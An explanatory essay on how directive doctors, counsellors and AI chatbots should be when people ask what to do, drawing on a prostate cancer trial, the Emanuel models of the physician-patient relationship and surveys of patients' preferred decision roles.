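# People who want to be told what to do, and how far an AI adviser should leave the choice to them

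## What does an adviser choose between when someone asks what to do?

People facing a choice ask doctors, lawyers, counsellors, friends and now AI chatbots for advice. Some want to hear the options and the reasons and then choose for themselves. Others want to hear which option is best, and some would rather the adviser chose. The adviser therefore has to decide how directive to be, which means how far to go from giving information towards telling the person which option to take.

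A 62-year-old man has early prostate cancer, found by a blood test before it had spread beyond the gland. He can have his prostate removed, have radiotherapy, or have regular tests and be treated only if the cancer seems to progress. He asks his doctor what he should do. Another person has an offer of a better-paid job in another city, describes it to a chatbot, and asks whether to take it.

The man's doctor has unusually good evidence about his three options. In ProtecT, a British trial, Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,643 men to one of them and followed the men for a median of 15 years. In each group, about 97% did not die of prostate cancer. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues, 2023) reports that side effects differed much more, based on the same men's answers about their daily lives.

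| Share of men who… | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| died of prostate cancer (median 15 years) | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| had cancer that spread (median 15 years) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| wore pads for urine leakage (years 7 to 12) | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| had erections firm enough for intercourse (year 7) | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| had faecal leakage (year 12) | 6% | 6% | 12% |

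No option is best on every outcome in the table. A man who most fears his cancer spreading has a reason to choose surgery or radiotherapy, while one who cares most about his sex life over the next few years has a reason to choose monitoring. The figures count each man under the option he was randomly assigned, although 61% of those assigned to monitoring had surgery or radiotherapy within 15 years. The trial's doctors had no modern MRI scans and monitored the men mainly with blood tests, so the review *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (2026) cautions against applying the figures directly to a man with confirmed low-risk cancer today.

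There is no trial evidence on whether this person should take the job offer. The chatbot can look up rents and tax rates, but it has to learn most of what matters from the person, such as their father's health, their partner's work and how much they like their present colleagues.

### From information to action

The chatbot could reply to the job question in any of these ways, from the least directive to the most:

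1. Information only: "The new job pays £12,000 more, and higher rent would take about half of that."
2. Questions that help the person reflect: "When you picture yourself there in a year, what do you miss?"
3. A conditional recommendation, which depends on a stated value or fact: "If staying near your family matters most, decline; if clearing your debts does, accept."
4. A recommendation with reasons: "I think you should decline, because your father's illness seems to worry you more than money does."
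5. A bare instruction: "Turn it down."
6. Deciding or acting for the person: "I have emailed the company to decline."

If the chatbot gives reasons, the person can check them. If it has misread the worry about the father, the person can see the mistake and discount the conclusion. A bare instruction doesn't allow that check, though the person can still ignore it. The person loses decisional control, meaning the final say, only when the adviser decides or acts for them. A recommendation, however firm, is a statement that one option is best for this person, who remains free to reject it.

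The list orders replies by what the adviser openly states. But an adviser can also steer by leaving things out, so an "information only" reply may settle the matter more thoroughly than a recommendation would. *Preference-sensitive care* (2007), a brief from the Dartmouth Atlas Project, which maps how American medicine varies by region, gives an example. In the early 1990s, 48% of older women with early breast cancer in the region of Elyria, Ohio, had surgery that spared the breast, compared with about 1% in Rapid City, South Dakota. A reporter who went to Rapid City found that one surgeon did nearly all the breast cancer operations, strongly favoured removing the whole breast, and did not offer his patients the alternative.

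### Four wishes behind one question

Someone who asks "What should I do?" may want information, a recommendation, reassurance, or for someone else to decide, and the helpful reply is quite different in each case.

If the man with cancer wants information, he'd like someone to explain the figures in the table so that he can decide for himself. If he wants a recommendation, he'd like the doctor's judgement about which option suits him, and he may well argue with it. If he wants someone else to decide, he is asking the doctor to pick a treatment and book it. Or he may have settled on surgery a week ago and now want to hear that it was a sensible choice, in which case he probably doesn't need to go through the complication rates again.

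How much a person wants to know (information preference) may not match how much of the decision they want to make (control preference). One patient might read every trial and still want the surgeon to choose, while another can't bear to hear the statistics but is certain he wants the cancer out and would be furious if anyone overruled him. Researchers usually use questionnaires to sort control preferences into active, collaborative and passive, and the results need some care to interpret.

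An adviser is most likely to confuse wanting a recommendation with wanting to hand over the choice. When a patient asks "what do you think is best?", a doctor who hears "you decide" may book an operation that the patient only wanted to discuss. A doctor who is anxious never to decide for anyone may hear the question as a threat to the patient's independence and give him a leaflet instead of a recommendation.

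### Autonomy and the ways to fail it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines individual autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person, living by reasons and motives that are one's own and do not come from manipulation or other distorting forces. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* defines personal autonomy more plainly as the capacity to decide for oneself and act on the decision. A man who lets his surgeon choose has given up some autonomy under the second definition, but under the first he may be exercising it, provided he has good reasons of his own to trust the surgeon.

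Paternalism is overriding or bypassing a person's own choice for their good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for it: the act (or omission) interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and whoever interferes does so only because they believe it will make the person better off. Consent separates paternalism from delegation, which is knowingly handing a decision to someone else. If two surgeons choose radiotherapy for their patients with equal kindness and for the same medical reasons, but only the first surgeon's patient had the chance to ask for this and did, then only the second surgeon acted paternalistically.

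The opposite failure is abdication. An adviser abdicates by withholding a requested recommendation that they could responsibly give, which leaves the person worse placed to choose. A doctor who gives no opinion to a man who doesn't want one has not abdicated, and neither has a chatbot that declines to judge a job offer because it has too little information about the person's life. This definition doesn't settle the ethical question of whether respect for autonomy ever requires a recommendation.

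Much depends on whether the decision is preference-sensitive, meaning that the best answer depends on the person's values as well as on the facts. The Dartmouth Atlas Project applies the term to treatments with significant trade-offs in the quality or length of life, such as those for early prostate cancer. It contrasts these with a broken hip, for which surgical repair is the accepted treatment and patient and surgeon want the same thing. Doctors who treat a preference-sensitive choice as if it were a broken hip can badly misjudge what patients want. The project's brief describes a Canadian study in which researchers found more than ten times as many people with knees bad enough to justify surgery as surgeons were operating on, but only 14% of the people they found preferred an operation when asked.

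The choice about the job offer is also preference-sensitive, though perhaps not entirely. If the new employer is about to go bankrupt, the person's feelings about the city hardly matter.

### How doctors and counsellors came to hold back

For much of the twentieth century, doctors decided and patients complied, sometimes against their own inclinations. According to *New Dimensions in Patient–Physician Interaction*, the reasoning was that only doctors had the medical knowledge, and society also credited them with special experience of the values at stake in illness.

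American courts helped to change this through informed consent, the rule that a doctor must get a patient's agreement and tell the patient enough to make that agreement meaningful. Before the 1970s, doctors set the standard for disclosure. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court ruled instead that doctors had a duty to give patients the facts they would need to judge the options for themselves.

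Ten years later a US presidential commission on medical ethics argued that handing all authority to the patient was also a mistake, and proposed shared decision making, in which the expert brings evidence, the person brings values, and they reach the choice together. Its supporters developed decision aids, which set out the options and help patients work out what they care about. According to the Dartmouth Atlas Project, when clinics in Denver and Seattle introduced one for men with benign prostate enlargement, the rate of surgery fell by 40%, while the rate at a comparison site in Tacoma did not change. The comparison covers only a few clinics, but it suggests that many men had been having operations they would have declined with better information.

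Counselling had already gone further. In non-directive counselling, founded by the American psychologist Carl Rogers, the counsellor helps the client think and avoids steering towards any option. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, a talk to the staff of two psychiatric hospitals in Kansas, Rogers (1946) told counsellors to give up advice, suggestion, persuasion, reassurance and questioning. Instead, they were to reflect the client's feelings back to him, to show that they understood and accepted those feelings. By that standard, even the chatbot's gentle question about life in the new city is too directive.

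Rogers based this on the claim that clients know more about their inner selves than any therapist can, and will find their own way forward in the right atmosphere. He thought his case records and early research supported this. The claim has some force for the person with the job offer, who may well be struggling to work out what they want. It has much less for the man with cancer, because he can't learn from self-exploration how often surgery leads to leakage.

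Rogers quoted a young minister in training whose clients kept asking him for a hint about the next step. The minister wondered whether it was right to leave them helpless when he might have shown them a way out. He resolved the doubt by asking himself whether he really believed in people's creative potential, or thought that the weak need the wise to lead them. Those two options leave out the counsellor who thinks a client is perfectly capable but knows something useful that the client doesn't.

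### Four ways to be a doctor

The best-known account of these options is *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), by two American physicians, Emanuel and Emanuel. It describes four ideal types and includes a speech for each, addressed to a woman with breast cancer. A physician of each type would tell the man with prostate cancer something like the following.

The paternalistic doctor acts as a guardian. He assumes everyone agrees on what counts as a good outcome, so he can identify the best treatment with little help from the patient, and he presents facts selected to encourage consent. He might say, "Surgery gets rid of the cancer, and you're young enough to recover well. The surgeon will see you on Thursday."

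The informative doctor is a technical expert who assumes the patient already knows his values and lacks only facts. She explains the survival rates, side effects and gaps in the evidence for all three options. Then she says, "Tell me which one you want and I'll arrange it." She doesn't recommend one because she is afraid of imposing her will.

The interpretive doctor is a counsellor. He expects the patient's values to be half-formed and perhaps in conflict, and tries to put them into words. He might say, "You've said more about your marriage than about the cancer, and regular tests don't seem to trouble you. That makes me think monitoring would suit you. Have I understood you?"

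The deliberative doctor is closer to a friend or teacher, and will argue about the values themselves. "You want it out because you hate knowing it's there. I understand that, but I think you're giving the fear too much weight. Surgery didn't lengthen men's lives in the trial, and it could do you a good deal of harm. I'd choose monitoring. Tell me where you think I'm wrong."

Both the interpretive and the deliberative doctor recommend monitoring here. They differ over whose ranking of values the recommendation rests on, which can easily lead them to recommend different things in other cases. In the breast cancer example, the interpretive doctor suggests radiotherapy without chemotherapy, because the woman has just divorced and gone back to work and has enough to cope with. The deliberative doctor urges her to join a chemotherapy trial, partly for the sake of future patients.

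Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. They object to the informative model mainly because people often don't know what they want, and because autonomy includes the ability to examine and revise one's desires, which other people can help with. They suspected that much so-called shared decision making was really the informative model, with the doctor in charge of facts and the patient in charge of values. They also warned that under the interpretive model, a rushed doctor may present his own values as the patient's. *Mind the gap* (2018), a small study of urologists and men with localised prostate cancer, gives some support to that worry. The urologists were poor at estimating what mattered most to their patients, and not significantly better than laypeople who knew only the patients' ages.

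The deliberative model is weakest in assuming that a doctor has the standing to judge a patient's values, and the Emanuels' examples make that assumption look stronger than it is. They point out that doctors already urge patients to stop smoking and to practise safer sex, and that the public approves. But many smokers wish they didn't smoke, so a doctor who urges them to quit is supporting something they already want. A man who accepts a high risk of leakage in return for a lower risk of spread hasn't obviously made a mistake, and a doctor who talks him out of it may only have swapped one reasonable preference for another. The Emanuels also argue from ideals and give no data on whether patients of deliberative doctors fare better.

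The Emanuels thought different situations called for different models. They accepted paternalism in emergencies, when the delay needed for consent could do irreversible harm, and thought the informative model might be right in a walk-in centre, where doctor and patient meet once and there is no time to learn what the patient values. A chatbot could adopt any of the four approaches on request. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (2025) reports a proof of concept in which GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, imitated each of them. Someone who opens a new chat and pastes in a job offer is much like the walk-in patient, but if someone has been telling the same chatbot about their father and their debts for months, there has been time to learn what they value.

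## How many people want someone else to decide, and how firm is that wish?

Doctors need to know what part a patient wants to play before they can adapt to it, and they often guess wrong. *The importance of patient preferences in treatment decisions* cites a study of people with high blood pressure in which doctors misjudged, 40% of the time, how much their patients wanted to discuss treatment. The doctors underestimated how much discussion and information the patients wanted, but overestimated how much they wanted to take part in the decision.

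Researchers have asked patients directly whether they want someone else to decide. Nearly all of them asked about decisions made with a doctor, so their figures don't show what people want from an AI adviser.

### Sorting five cards

Most of this research uses the Control Preferences Scale. Brom, Hopmans and colleagues (2014), in *Congruence between patients’ preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, reviewed 44 papers that compared the role patients wanted with the role they felt they had, and 38 of the papers used this scale. Degner, Sloan and Venkatesh (1997), in *The Control Preferences Scale*, describe five cards, each with a cartoon and a statement of one role:

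- A: the patient makes the final decision.
- B: the patient makes it after seriously considering the doctor's opinion.
- C: patient and doctor share responsibility for it.
- D: the doctor makes it after seriously considering the patient's opinion.
- E: the patient leaves every treatment decision to the doctor.

The patient compares the cards two at a time until all five are in order of preference. Researchers analyse the order with unfolding theory, the psychologist Clyde Coombs's method for studying rankings. It assumes that the five roles lie along a line from patient control to doctor control, and that each person has a favourite point on that line and likes a role less the further it is from that point. A woman whose first choice is B should therefore rank C above D and D above E. Only 16 of the 120 possible orders fit this pattern. If she puts B first and E second, she may have misunderstood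 the task or be thinking about something other than control.

Many researchers now leave out the comparisons. *Predicting the preferences for involvement in medical decision making*, a German study of inpatients with mental disorders, had patients sort the cards and analysed only their first choice. This is quicker, but researchers can no longer check whether the answers are consistent.

Researchers usually reduce the five cards to three groups, calling people who choose A or B active, those who choose C collaborative, and those who choose D or E passive. The passive group therefore includes both people who want their surgeon to listen carefully to them and then decide, and people who want nothing to do with the decision.

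### Asking about the facts and the choice separately

The man with prostate cancer might choose card E because he can't interpret a biopsy, but still care a lot about which side effects he has to live with. Two other questionnaires make it easier to tell what he means by that choice.

*Measuring patients' desire for autonomy* (Ende, Kazis and colleagues, 1989) introduced the Autonomy Preference Index, which separately measures how much patients want to make decisions and how much they want to be informed. In *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health‐care decision making* (Zizzo, Bell and colleagues, 2016), 65 people with early Parkinson's disease completed a modified version with six statements about decisions, such as that you should follow your doctor's advice even if you disagree with it, and eight about information. They rated how far they agreed with each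 statement, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 100. They also read five short cases and said who should make three decisions in each, on a scale from the doctor alone to the patient alone.

Ende and colleagues found that patients very much wanted to be informed but preferred doctors to make most decisions. How much patients wanted information was almost unrelated to how much they wanted to decide (the correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The people with Parkinson's averaged 88 for wanting information and 63 for wanting to decide. These scores don't sort anyone into a passive group, so they can't be compared with a percentage from the card sort.

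The Canadian health policy researcher Raisa Deber and her colleagues developed the Problem-Solving Decision-Making Scale, which separates tasks that have a right answer from tasks that depend on what the patient values. *How Consumerist Do People Want to Be?* (Urowitz and Deber, 2008) lists its six questions. Four are about solving the problem: who should determine the likely causes of the symptoms, the treatment options, the risks and benefits of each option, and how likely those risks and benefits are. The other two are about choosing: who should decide how acceptable the risks and benefits are to the patient, and who should select the treatment. For the man with prostate cancer, estimating the likelihood of leakage is part of solving the problem, while deciding how much he would mind it is part of choosing.

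Patients answer each question on a scale from 1 (the doctor alone) to 5 (the patient alone). The researchers average the answers for each of the two tasks separately. An average below 3 counts as handing the task over, from 3 to just under 4 as sharing it, and 4 or more as keeping it. Patients who hand over both tasks are classed as passive, those who keep the problem solving as autonomous, and nearly all others as shared.

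Urowitz and Deber gave the questions to people with HIV in Ontario, whom many observers thought unusually well informed and determined to make their own decisions. When the 421 who answered imagined developing a new rash, 21% were classed as passive, 79% as shared and one person as autonomous. Although 89% handed over the problem solving, only 21% handed over the choice. A researcher who had asked only the first four questions, which covered problem solving, could have reported that nearly nine in ten were passive.

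The finding that only one patient was autonomous is just as easy to misread. About 27% of the group wanted to choose their treatment themselves, and many of them would probably have picked card A or B. They didn't count as autonomous because they were happy for a doctor to make the diagnosis, which is hardly a sign that they wanted to be told what to do.

Two surveys of the American public got very different results. In one, led by the physician Wendy Levinson, 96% of 2,765 people wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion, yet 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor (reported in ENTtoday, 2006). In the other, 2,383 adults imagined having cancer with a moderate chance of survival, and 8% preferred a passive role. The second survey used a more specific situation, which may explain part of the gap. Brom, Hopmans and colleagues found that a passive role was the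 most common preference in 12 of the 29 groups of patients asked about treatment decisions in general, but in only 2 of the 22 groups asked about a particular treatment.

### How many patients prefer each role

*Preferred Roles in Treatment Decision Making Among Patients With Cancer* (Singh, Sloan and colleagues, 2010) pooled six studies of 3,491 patients in the United States and Canada. About 26% preferred an active role, 49% a collaborative one and 25% a passive one. *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer* (Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues, 2020) pooled four German surveys of 7,169 men. In that sample, 32% preferred an active role, 62% a collaborative one and only 5.5% a passive one.

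| Card | US and Canada: wanted | US and Canada: had | Germany: wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Patient decides | 4.7% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| B. Patient decides after considering the doctor's opinion | 21.5% | 26.0% | 30.0% |
| C. They share the decision | 49.1% | 34.3% | 62.2% |
| D. Doctor decides after considering the patient's opinion | 15.3% | 13.9% | 4.8% |
| E. Patient leaves it all to the doctor | 9.4% | 21.7% | 0.7% |

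Few people wanted either extreme. In North America, about 9% wanted to leave everything to the doctor, although researchers would call 25% passive. But 22% said everything had been left to the doctor.

The German figure for passive men probably understates how many patients in general prefer a passive role. Nearly two thirds of the men were using an online decision aid, and most of the rest belonged to support groups. Men who seek such help are presumably keener than most to take part in the decision. Those who answered the survey on paper were about twice as likely to prefer a passive role as those who answered online (9.5% against 4.2%). Ihrig and colleagues cite a study in which family doctors recruited 3,312 Germans over 64 at routine check-ups. Of these, 46% preferred an active role, 30% a collaborative one and 24% a passive one.

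Smaller studies vary even more. In the groups that Brom, Hopmans and colleagues reviewed, the share of patients who preferred a passive role ranged from 4% of 32 American women with breast cancer to 80% of a British group with colorectal cancer. Two Canadian studies of prostate cancer, seven years apart, found 58% and 8%, but in samples of only 57 and 80 patients. A single figure for "patients" therefore means little without knowing what was asked and who answered.

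### Whether patients get the role they want

Singh and colleagues could compare the role patients wanted with the role they reported having for 2,742 of the North American patients. About 30% reported an active role, 34% a collaborative one and 36% a passive one. 61% had the role they wanted, compared with the roughly one third who would have if doctors had assigned roles in the same proportions without regard to patients' wishes.

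Patients who wanted to share the decision were the least likely to get the role they wanted. About 52% of them did, compared with 68% of those who wanted an active role and 73% of those who wanted a passive one. Only 6% of patients wanted an active role and had a passive one, or the reverse. Women and men wanted similar roles, but 40% of women reported having a passive one, compared with 24% of men. Many of the women had breast cancer and many of the men had prostate cancer, so the difference may come from the diseases or the clinics.

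Brom, Hopmans and colleagues found nearly the same average, with 60% of patients having the part in decisions that they wanted. In 36 groups, more of the remaining patients wanted a larger part than a smaller one, while in 9 groups more wanted a smaller part. Every study included some people who felt they had been given too much to decide.

These results depend partly on when people were asked. On average, 53% matched in studies that asked for the preference before the decision, and 63% in studies that asked afterwards. A passive role was the most common preference in 2 of the 15 groups asked beforehand and 12 of the 37 asked afterwards. Someone who went along with a surgeon's choice and recovered well may sincerely report having wanted the surgeon to decide.

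This may help explain why, in the North American data, 84% of American patients had the role they wanted but only 54% of Canadians did. Most of the Americans were cancer survivors looking back, while the Canadians answered around the time of diagnosis or before treatment. Singh and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the two health systems.

### Who is most likely to want a passive role

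Older people and people with less education choose passive roles more often. In the North American studies, 49% of patients who had only been to grade school preferred a passive role, compared with 32% of those who had finished high school and 22% of those with more education. Among patients over 50, 32% preferred a passive role, compared with 21% of younger patients. Among the German men with prostate cancer, 48% of those under 51 wanted an active role, compared with 29% of those over 70.

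A doctor who relied on these tendencies would often be wrong. Half of the patients with the least schooling did not want a passive role, and neither did 93% of the German men over 70. In the *BMJ*, Politi and colleagues warn doctors not to assume that older or less educated patients can't or don't want to take part.

In Ende and colleagues' study, patients' health and social background explained only 19% of the variation in how much they wanted to decide. *Patients' preferences for participation in clinical decision making*, a review of published surveys, puts the limit at about 20% and concludes that a doctor can learn what a particular patient wants only by asking. Singh and colleagues report a model that explained 62% and included country and tumour stage. They still found that individual differences mattered most, and that none of these characteristics was enough to predict what a patient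 would prefer.

Where people live seems to matter too, although the comparisons are rough. Among the Parkinson's patients, who attended a Canadian clinic, 37% agreed that the doctor, not the patient, should make the important medical decisions. In *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients*, a survey of 406 people with chronic diseases in central Ethiopia, 83% agreed with nearly the same statement. The Canadian patients were highly educated and their clinic made a point of involving them, so we can't infer much about national culture from the gap alone.

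Serious illness has a less predictable effect. Most patients in the study by Ende and colleagues wanted less say as the illness became more severe. *What Role Do Patients Wish to Play in Treatment Decision Making?* (Kraetschmer, Irvine and Deber, 1996) surveyed 300 people at a Toronto hospital who were having an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels. These patients were more willing to hand over control when they imagined having chest pain, which might kill them, than when they imagined having urinary or fertility problems.

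About 57% of the people with Parkinson's agreed that they would want the doctor to take greater control as their illness got worse. But when they read about specific cases, they wanted more control for themselves as the disease progressed. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average amount of control they wanted rose from 4.4 for routine care to 4.9 for worsening symptoms and 6.7 for emotional distress.

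Deber's distinction between solving a problem and choosing an outcome helps explain much of this. A possible heart attack calls for quick expert judgement, and few patients would want to make that judgement themselves. Deciding whether to move into a care home, or to accept the sickness of chemotherapy for a few more months of life, depends mainly on what the patient cares about. Severe illness probably makes people more willing to hand over a decision when it makes the decision more technical, and less willing when it raises questions about how they want to live.

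### One patient, several answers

Some evidence suggests that the preference is a lasting trait. Singh and colleagues cite a study of 5,199 adults in Wisconsin whose preferred roles changed little over time. But a person can keep the same general attitude and still want more say in some decisions than in others.

Zizzo and colleagues interviewed 20 of their Parkinson's patients, some of whom wanted the doctor to make certain decisions but not others. One left the doses to the neurologist, whose expertise the patient would never have, but insisted on deciding alone whether to move house. Another thought the doctor should decide about medication, because he knew its effects, but that patients should decide whether to have a treatment like chemotherapy at all.

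Even the patients who handed over the final decision wanted to hear and discuss the options, and they pointed out that they would still have to consent. When the interviewers asked what should happen if doctor and patient couldn't agree, most patients wanted the last word. A minority would have followed the doctor, provided they trusted him and he had told them enough. Many, then, were content for the doctor to choose as long as they could accept the choice, but wanted to be able to take the decision back if they couldn't.

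Cancer patients in China show a similar split. Researchers asked 1,422 of them separate questions about getting information, weighing up the treatments and controlling the final decision. Most strongly wanted to get information and weigh up the treatments, but they varied widely in how much they wanted to control the decision. A single question about who should decide would have missed the two wishes that most of them shared.

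Patients also find the cards hard to use. Brom, Pasman and colleagues interviewed 28 Dutch people with incurable brain or bowel cancer for *Patients' Preferences for Participation in Treatment Decision-Making at the End of Life* (2014). Almost all struggled to pick one card because they could imagine wanting different roles in different situations, and one person never managed it. Of the other 27, nobody chose A, nine chose B, ten chose C, six chose D and two chose E.

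Their reasons didn't always fit the labels. One man chose B because he thought it unfair to dump such a decision on a doctor, but he meant to follow his doctor's advice: "He's the cancer specialist, I'm a tiler." Another man said he saw no reason to take charge yet. He expected to begin with D, move on to C and reach B only near the end, when he might want to stop treatment. The researchers recorded him under B, which would normally class him as an active patient.

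Several others expected the same change. They wanted the doctor's expertise to carry more weight while treatment could still prolong their lives, and thought they would want more say once treatment had less to offer and quality of life mattered more. These were predictions, since the interviews took place before the patients had to make the later decisions.

### Explaining the options first and then asking

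Someone who says "you decide" before hearing the options may simply mean that they don't know enough to choose. In *Do prostate cancer patients want to choose their own radiation treatment?*, Van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues (2006) tested whether such an answer predicts what people do once they know more. Their Dutch study followed 150 men with localised prostate cancer, whose average age was 70.

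The men first said how much they wanted to take part in decisions. They then went through a decision aid that compared two doses of radiation, 70 and 74 gray, and explained how each affected the chance of cure and side effects. Each man could then choose a dose or leave the choice to his doctor. If he chose a dose, the doctors gave him that one.

Most of the men, 79%, chose for themselves. What they had said before learning about the doses did not significantly predict whether they would. Men who felt more hopeless were more likely to decline to choose, and hopelessness was the only characteristic that still predicted this after the researchers controlled for the others. The researchers recommended informing patients first and then asking what role they prefer.

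That advice is sensible, but the study doesn't show that the first answer was worthless. With only 150 men, a modest link between the two answers could easily fail to reach statistical significance (the p-value was 0.10). The choice was also narrow, because the men were already going to have radiotherapy and were choosing between two doses their doctors were willing to give. A man might gladly pick a dose and still want a surgeon or an oncologist to tell him whether to have treatment at all.

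The same project also compared the men with patients who had usual care. *Offering a Treatment Choice in the Irradiation of Prostate Cancer* (Van Tol-Geerdink, Leer and colleagues, 2008) concluded that offering patients a choice of treatment left them better informed and more active without harming their well-being. According to the registry entry *Patient involvement in prostate cancer treatment decisions*, the researchers did not assign patients to the groups at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

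Other findings link wanting a passive role to having less information, though none shows which comes first. The people with HIV who preferred a passive role used 6 sources of information on average, compared with about 8 for the rest. *Empowering patients in decision‐making in radiation oncology* describes a study in which men with prostate cancer who preferred a passive role were less satisfied with the information they had received. In *Shared decision-making experiences regarding urinary diversion among Chinese patients*, an interview study of people with bladder cancer, those who had already learned something from relatives or friends were more confident about taking part in the decision. People may leave the decision to others because they know little, but those who never meant to decide also have less reason to read up on it.

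### Whether people do better in the role they asked for

Singh and colleagues argue that pressing a patient to decide is as harmful as excluding one who wants to decide. That may be true, but they measured only the roles patients wanted and had, not how the patients fared. Studies that did measure how patients fared had mixed results.

Brom, Hopmans and colleagues describe a study of women with breast cancer in which those who took part as much as they wanted had lower depression scores than those who took part less. The same study found no link between having the role they wanted and quality of life, and neither did a study of people with advanced lung cancer. Brom, Pasman and colleagues cite research in which patients who were less satisfied with their role felt more regret about the decision. But someone whose treatment went badly may well regret the decision and resent how they made it,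 even if their role didn't affect the outcome.

A larger part in the decision may help even people who didn't ask for one. *Most cancer patients prefer shared decision making*, a report on research by Kehl and colleagues, says that patients who had shared the decision rated the quality of their care more highly, including those who preferred a less active role. They also rated their doctors' communication more highly. Two commentators, Sarah Hawley and Reshma Jagsi, weren't surprised by the communication ratings, because the questions covered things that a doctor deciding alone is likely to leave out. They found the ratings of care more persuasive.

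This counts against the idea that doctors should simply take whichever role the patient names. A woman who chooses card D may still value the explanation and attention that usually come with a shared decision, and she may lose them if her doctor takes her answer as permission to skip the conversation. The people with HIV who preferred a passive role were about as satisfied with their part in decisions as those who preferred to share. However, nearly 90% of the whole group were satisfied, so any difference would have been hard to detect.

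Some evidence also suggests that active patients have better health. Brom, Hopmans and colleagues cite a study that linked active participation with better physical and social functioning and less fatigue. The German men who preferred an active role also reported a better quality of life than those who preferred a passive one. But it is at least as likely that feeling well gives people more energy for making decisions as that making decisions improves their health.

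A direct test would randomly assign patients to doctors who either followed their preferred role or didn't, and compare the results. The four randomised trials in the review by Brom, Hopmans and colleagues instead tested decision aids and other ways to prepare patients, and more preparation didn't always bring the role patients had closer to the one they wanted. In an Australian trial, cancer patients received either a package that encouraged them to ask questions and explained their rights, or a control booklet. About 50% of the package group had the role they wanted, compared with 57% of the control group, and 31% ended up wanting a larger role than they had, compared with 13% of the control group.

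Brom, Hopmans and colleagues also worry that following patients' stated wishes could make care less fair. Older and less educated patients ask for passive roles more often, and they often most need someone to look after their interests. Encouraging them to take part might improve their care, but some studies in the review found that pushing patients to decide led to regret, anxiety or less confidence in the choice. The Dutch radiotherapy team was less likely to make either mistake, because it explained the two doses to every man and then let him decline the choice, which about one in five did.

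## What are people asking when they ask "What would you do?"

Outside a study, someone who wants help with a decision may just ask "What would you do?", and the doctor has to work out what kind of answer would help. *Doctor, What Would You Do?* (Tucker Edmonds, Torke and colleagues, 2015) cites observations of family meetings in intensive care, where roughly 30% to 40% of patients or relatives asked the doctor to recommend whether to limit life support.

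The question can mean at least five things:

1. What would you choose for yourself, with your own values and circumstances?
2. What would you choose if you had my values and circumstances?
3. What do you recommend, as a professional?
4. I'm leaning towards one option. Is that acceptable?
5. Will you share the responsibility for this decision?

Tucker Edmonds and colleagues suggest other reasons patients ask. Some want empathy. Some have no idea how to approach the decision and need to hear what a person in their position should consider. Others want to know whether the doctor would offer the same options to his own mother or sister.

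Suppose the man with prostate cancer asks his doctor, "What would you do?" The doctor knows he himself would lie awake over an untreated cancer. He would have surgery, because in the British trial the cancer spread in fewer of the men assigned to surgery than of those assigned to monitoring. The patient doesn't mind regular tests but cares a great deal about his sex life, and sexual problems were more common in the surgery group. If he is asking what the doctor would choose for himself, a true answer is "I'd have the operation", but if he is asking what suits his own values, a true answer is "In your place I'd choose monitoring." If he wants the second answer and gets the first, he may have an operation that fits his doctor's values better than his own.

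The doctor's recommendation could differ from both. If the man has missed most of his appointments this year, the doctor may doubt that he will turn up for years of blood tests and therefore recommend radiotherapy.

Taken literally, "What would you do if you were me?" may have no answer, since nobody can be two people at once. But the doctor only has to work out which option the patient's values favour. He'll usually need to ask about those values, because doctors are poor at guessing what matters most to their patients, as the study of urologists found.

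### Why people want a personal answer

The Incidental Economist's *What would you do if it were your kid?* quotes a doctor's article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that gives two reasons why families ask doctors what they would do. One is that many people assume doctors choose the best treatment for themselves and their families. The other is that families want the doctor to see them as people and become personally involved. This doctor had sometimes asked families what they meant, and they looked puzzled, as they just wanted to know what the doctor would do.

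A paediatrician writing for KevinMD (2013) calls "What would you do?" perhaps the most gratifying question she is asked, because it shows that the parents trust her judgement as a person as well as a doctor. Pallimed's *What would you do if it were your kid?* (2013) treats the question as an invitation to show empathy. If parents want empathy, naming a treatment straight away could fail to provide it, even if it's the right treatment.

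### What psychiatrists say when a patient asks

Mendel and colleagues (2010) tested whether the question gets doctors to reveal their own preferences. They gave questionnaires to 515 psychiatrists at the annual congress of the German Psychiatric Association, almost 90% of those they approached. Each psychiatrist read one of two short cases and chose between two treatments. The researchers had picked treatments so that the evidence didn't clearly favour either one.

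In one case, a patient had felt increasingly sad and tired for three weeks, struggled to go to work and no longer enjoyed hobbies. The options were an antidepressant or watchful waiting, which means delaying treatment to see how things develop. In the other, a patient with schizophrenia who sometimes forgot to take medication was having a relapse. The psychiatrist could choose antipsychotic tablets or a depot, a long-acting injection that spares the patient from having to remember a daily dose.

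The researchers randomly gave each psychiatrist one of three roles. Some made a regular recommendation to the patient. Others imagined that they had the illness and chose a treatment for themselves. The rest imagined that the patient had asked, "What would you do if you were me, doctor?"

| Treatment chosen | Regular recommendation | Asked "What would you do if you were me?" | Choosing for themselves |
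|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant (rather than waiting) | 79.3% | 81.4% | 39.1% |
| Depot injection (rather than tablets) | 46.4% | 58.8% | 14.1% |

The psychiatrists who were asked "What would you do?" answered much like those making a regular recommendation, and the small differences between the two groups could easily be chance. Both groups differed sharply from the psychiatrists choosing for themselves. In the depression case, the gap between 81% and 39% means that at least four in ten psychiatrists would have named a treatment they wouldn't have picked for themselves when the patient asked.

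The psychiatrists may have understood the patient to be asking for a recommendation, so this doesn't show that they were lying. The questionnaire encouraged that reading, because after reading the patient's question they had to say which treatment they would recommend. A psychiatrist who would have told a real patient "I'd wait, but I recommend the tablets" could record only the recommendation. The study shows that the question didn't change what psychiatrists recommended, but it is weaker evidence that they would have kept their own preferences to themselves.

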